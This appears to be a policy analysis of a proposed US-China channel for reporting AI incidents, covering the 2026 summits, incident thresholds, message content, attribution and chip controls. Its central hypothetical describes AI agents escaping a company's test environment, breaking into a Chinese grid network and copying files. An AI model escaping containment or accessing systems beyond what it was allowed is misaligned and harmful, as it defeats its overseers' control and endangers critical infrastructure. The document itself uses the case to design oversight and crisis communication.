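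Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after the summit Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Bessent's protocol concerned criminals and terrorists, whom both governments would oppose. An incident channel would require more of both governments, because one may have to tell the other that a company in its own country has caused the harm.

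On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade talks with Washington, in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported that Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, despite the earlier talks in Geneva, so Beijing seems to regard the talks with Bessent as a fresh start.

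### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last night, and the Chinese government published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
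| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both countries agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese account calls it AI throughout. The difference is harmless as long as the American term covers all AI, but China might one day question whether an accident with a fairly simple system counts as a "super intelligence" incident.

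The two accounts otherwise match closely, but neither defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

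One reason for the lack of detail may be that the negotiators ran out of time. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that the two sides had put off specific questions until November.

### Whether the dialogue has met

There is no public evidence that a formal round of the dialogue took place in November 2026, or that the channel was working by early December. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department but did not name it.

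Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said in the same speech that the two countries were still establishing the channel. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. When Bessent listed the results on television the next day, he spoke about human involvement in military decisions, but AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as planned for that month in an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

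The silence is fairly strong evidence, because the two governments were quick to announce other meetings. On 19 November the Chinese commerce ministry said that a new US-China trade board had met by video six days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the silence is not conclusive, because officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives their officials another deadline.

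### A break-in that nobody ordered

The channel's design is easiest to judge through a hypothetical case. An American company is testing several hundred AI agents on a Friday evening. The agents find a route to the internet that the engineers had missed and get into the control network of a Chinese electricity company. They copy files but switch nothing off, which is much the same as what spies would do if they were preparing to sabotage the grid.

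| Hours after the break-in | American company | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has noticed nothing | Knows nothing | Knows nothing |
| 6 | Has noticed nothing | Knows nothing | Learns of the break-in and traces it to an American data centre |
| 20 | Finds the escape in its logs and stops the test | Knows nothing | Suspects preparations for sabotage |
| 24 | Calls Washington | Learns what happened | Considers how to respond |
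| 26 | Hands over its logs | Sends a message to Beijing | Compares the message with its own records |

The two governments first have to agree that this is an incident. It would be better to base the threshold on what the other side could see than on damage, because a government can misread a harmless intrusion as easily as a harmful one. A threshold based on damage would exclude this case, since the lights stayed on. Each government could, for example, promise to report any case in which AI agents entered, without permission, a computer in the other country that belonged to a power grid, a bank, a hospital or the armed forces. This rule would exclude chatbots that give bad advice, which would keep the number of messages manageable.

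Chinese and American experts have already worked on such thresholds. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. At its thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", and tested their ideas on specific scenarios, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). Yuyuan Tantian lists the same questions first for the official dialogue, where the two governments would need to agree on what makes a risk major and when a model's behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.

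### Who would notice, and who would call

In the invented case, the Chinese government learns of the break-in 18 hours before the US government does. Such a gap is likely because Chinese and US rules serve different purposes. China requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents to the authorities within about an hour. California's law on advanced AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if somebody is killed or injured, so it might not require a company to report this break-in.

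Washington could shorten the gap by requiring AI companies to tell one federal office within a few hours when their agents escape. The channel should carry questions as well as reports. If Beijing had asked at hour 6 whether anyone was running tests from that data centre, American officials might have found the company before its own engineers noticed. Beijing would have had to reveal that it had spotted the intrusion, which intelligence services dislike doing, but it would have received an explanation much sooner.

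The channel also needs people who are allowed to answer at any hour. Bessent and He know each other and have their presidents' confidence, but neither can always be on duty. If a senior Chinese official had to approve the first reply, the channel would probably fail as the military lines have, with calls going unanswered for a day. It would be better to use duty officers who have a standard form and permission to use it, as the US-Russian risk reduction centres have done since the 1980s. The officers would need authority to acknowledge a message, pass it on, and say when the next one will come, all without asking anyone.

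In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a similar hotline for cybercrime cases. There is little public evidence that it helped in any serious case. It was set up for police and security officials who could take weeks to investigate a crime, but officials might have only a few hours to respond to an AI incident.

### What the message should contain

A first message at hour 26 could be short, rather like the reports that governments must send after a reactor accident. For the power company's case it might cover:

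- when the test began, when the agents escaped and when the company stopped them
- which Chinese machines they entered, and which stolen passwords they used
- which data centre they worked from, and whether any copies may still be running
- what the company does not yet know, and when Washington will write again

The list of machines and passwords matters most, because it is far better evidence than a denial that the United States did not order the intrusion. If the intrusion were a deliberate American operation, sending the list would ruin it, since the Chinese company could lock the intruders out within minutes. A government that had not ordered the intrusion would lose almost nothing by sending the list.

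Some invented numbers show how much better a full list is as evidence than a denial. Suppose that Chinese analysts begin with even odds that the intrusion was deliberate and that, as in the earlier missile alarm example, 90% of attackers and 98% of innocent governments would send a denial. Only 5% of attackers would send a full list within a day, compared with 60% of innocent governments, since some of those would not yet know what had happened.

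| What Beijing receives within a day | Share of attackers | Share of innocent governments | Estimated chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| A full list | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| No list | 95% | 40% | 70% |

If faster reporting by companies raised the innocent share from 60% to 90%, a full list would lower the estimate to 5%, but a missing list would raise it to 90%. As with launch notices, silence looks worse as the channel improves. This is a reason to set modest deadlines at first and to let each side report that it is still looking.

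Beijing can check the message against its own records. If the times and machines match, and the list includes machines that Chinese investigators had not yet found, the message is accurate and useful. The investigators can then remove the intruders and see whether any activity continues. But a careful attacker could disclose a few dozen machines and keep access to others, so a match cannot prove that the list is complete. If 20% of attackers would do this convincingly, the estimate after a list would be 25% instead of 8%.

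### What each side should refrain from meanwhile

A message gives the other side a reason to wait only if both sides know what waiting involves. The company would keep all its agents switched off and preserve the logs. Washington would promise not to let its intelligence agencies read the files that the agents had copied, though Beijing could not verify this. Beijing would repair its own network but would not break into American ones in return, and neither side would raise the readiness of its armed forces without explaining why. A fixed period of perhaps 48 hours would be safer than an open-ended pause, because a government planning an attack could take advantage of a rival that waited indefinitely for an explanation.

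The Track 2 proposals by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. In a worse version of this case, the escaped agents would have entered a computer at a Chinese missile warning centre, breaking both proposed rules without any person deciding to attack. The rules would still have been useful if both governments had already agreed to them. Washington could have admitted a breach that both sides considered wrong, and Beijing would have had less reason to see the intrusion as US policy.

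Both proposals are easier to apply to armed forces than to companies. A commander can forbid a unit to attack certain targets, but an AI company testing its agents would need to know which addresses to block. Neither government will publish a list of the computers that serve its nuclear forces, because attackers could use it to find them. Physically disconnecting test systems from the internet is a cruder safeguard but requires no such list.

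### The case for starting small

Lonergan sees the channel as a confidence-building measure, which implies modest ambitions. She also notes that China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", so the idea behind the channel is not only American. This counts against the view that Beijing joined only to please Trump. But China risked little by publishing a position paper, and its officials' willingness to report an embarrassing incident will be a better test.

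Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS also fears that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, she thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and favours narrow steps such as shared terminology, technical exchanges on safety testing, communication about incidents, and exercises in which both sides work through the same scenario. An exercise based on the power company's case would soon show whether an official in Beijing was authorised to reply at the weekend.

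In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, emphasize routine contact. The article's full title calls for "a habit of talking". Writing hours before the White House published its fact sheet, they said the September summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That is still partly right, since the two governments have issued matching statements rather than a signed text.

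The argument for using the channel routinely is persuasive because serious incidents may be rare. Staff who handle one message a year will be slow and nervous, and their superiors will want to read every word. Reports of minor incidents would give staff practice and give both countries a record of how AI systems fail, which Yuyuan Tantian considers necessary for learning to control them. Abiri calls the channel a good first step but objects that notifications help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would partly address this, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

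### Attribution and secrets

The invented case is relatively easy, because one known company ran the agents on its own machines. Someone in a third country could instead download a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, and use it to attack an American hospital from rented servers in Singapore. The Chinese developer would not see this happening, so Beijing would have nothing to report. It could still answer a question from Washington, for example by saying which safeguards the original model had and how people usually remove them.

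A government could also use the channel to disguise an attack as an accident. It might send AI agents into a rival's network and blame a laboratory if the victim noticed. It could make this excuse without the channel, but the channel would give the excuse an official form. The best defence is to insist on a full list of affected machines. The excuse would also stop being believable if repeated accidents always reached valuable military targets.

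Honest governments have secrets to protect too. The logs of a model's escape show what the model can do, how its developer tests it and which safeguards failed, all of which a rival company would like to know. They may also reveal a flaw in widely used software that nobody else has found. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report such flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence services use them. An American company might therefore worry that explaining how its agents got into a Chinese network would help Chinese hackers get into thousands of American networks.

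Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking and secrecy is less severe here than for nuclear command software. Washington can name the machines the agents entered without describing the model. It can also withhold the details of a software flaw until the manufacturer has fixed it, as security researchers normally do.

### Chips

China complained about American technology restrictions in Geneva in 2024, and the United States has since added more. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" (November 2026) that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

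Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. In the same interview, he argued that the United States should keep its lead because Chinese models were "dangerous" and attackers were using them. A Chinese official might conclude that Washington would use any incident Beijing reported to argue for tighter controls.

Export controls also make honest reporting risky for Chinese companies. A useful report would identify the data centre where the AI agents had been running. If it used smuggled chips, or was in Malaysia and had rented out its computers without a licence, American investigators could use the report as evidence. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls, much as some aviation authorities promise not to punish pilots for mistakes they report themselves.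 No official on either side has publicly proposed this, and the US Congress would probably dislike it.

Beijing might also hold back the dialogue in protest, as it held back nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. The lack of any announced meeting in November would be consistent with this, but there is no direct evidence that Beijing is doing so. The consultant George Chen, whom Ng quotes, gives a simpler reason for slow progress. He says the two governments find farm trade much easier to deal with than AI and chips and would rather show results there first.

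### Different aims and too many agencies

The two governments want different things from talks on AI, though the difference has narrowed. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation considered loss of control a theoretical problem. By autumn 2026, Yuyuan Tantian was arguing that both sides should find out immediately when a model escapes, and should agree on deadlines, what information to share and consequences for failing to report. These proposals are more demanding than any the United States has made publicly. But China has not published an official agenda, and Tsinghua CISS complains that this lets the United States shape much of the discussion.

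The two governments disagree more broadly about who should make the rules for AI. China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should play the central role in governing AI, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel can largely avoid this disagreement, because the two governments can warn each other without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

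Deciding which agencies should handle the messages is harder. Bessent and He deal mainly with economic policy. Neither runs a cyber defence centre or an army, and neither can make an AI company hand over its logs immediately without help from other officials. The two armed forces are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, and the presidents agreed to speed it up at the same September summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If agents escaped from an American company into a Chinese naval network, it is unclear which of the two channels would carry the message. The simplest remedy would be for each duty officer to accept any message and forward it to the right agency.

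Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreement between leaders may not lead to practical cooperation because bureaucracies are fragmented. It warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and approve the next steps, the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process". Even that may be too optimistic, since no channel has been set up so far. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first if the federal government was slow. California already receives incident reports from many of the largest AI companies, but a state cannot speak for the United States in a crisis.

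### Russia's absence

Russia takes no part in the US-China dialogue and has no publicly known AI incident channel with either country. Russian and Chinese diplomats compared views on military AI in early 2024, and in May of that year Vladimir Putin and Xi agreed to consult regularly on AI technology. Neither government has said that it must report incidents to the other.

Russian companies are well behind the American and Chinese leaders in AI, so their experiments are less likely to cause such an incident. But an incident could still hit Russian networks, and criminals in Russia can run the same open-weight models as anyone else. In 2026, American agents that strayed into a Russian military network might be even more dangerous than agents in a Chinese one, because Russia keeps many of its nuclear weapons ready to launch and is at war with a country the United States has armed.

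Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, has proposed extending the US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons to Russia, Britain and France, according to AI Safety in China. An incident channel could expand in the same way, and the three-way dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to propose this.

Washington and Moscow have an older channel that might work for AI incidents. In 2013 they agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for urgent questions about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but it probably didn't change Russian behaviour. If an official in Washington learned that runaway agents had entered a Russian warning system, they could use the same link to send Moscow a list of the affected machines. The Russian officers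 would at least be used to receiving messages from the United States, which nobody can yet say of a Chinese office for AI incidents.
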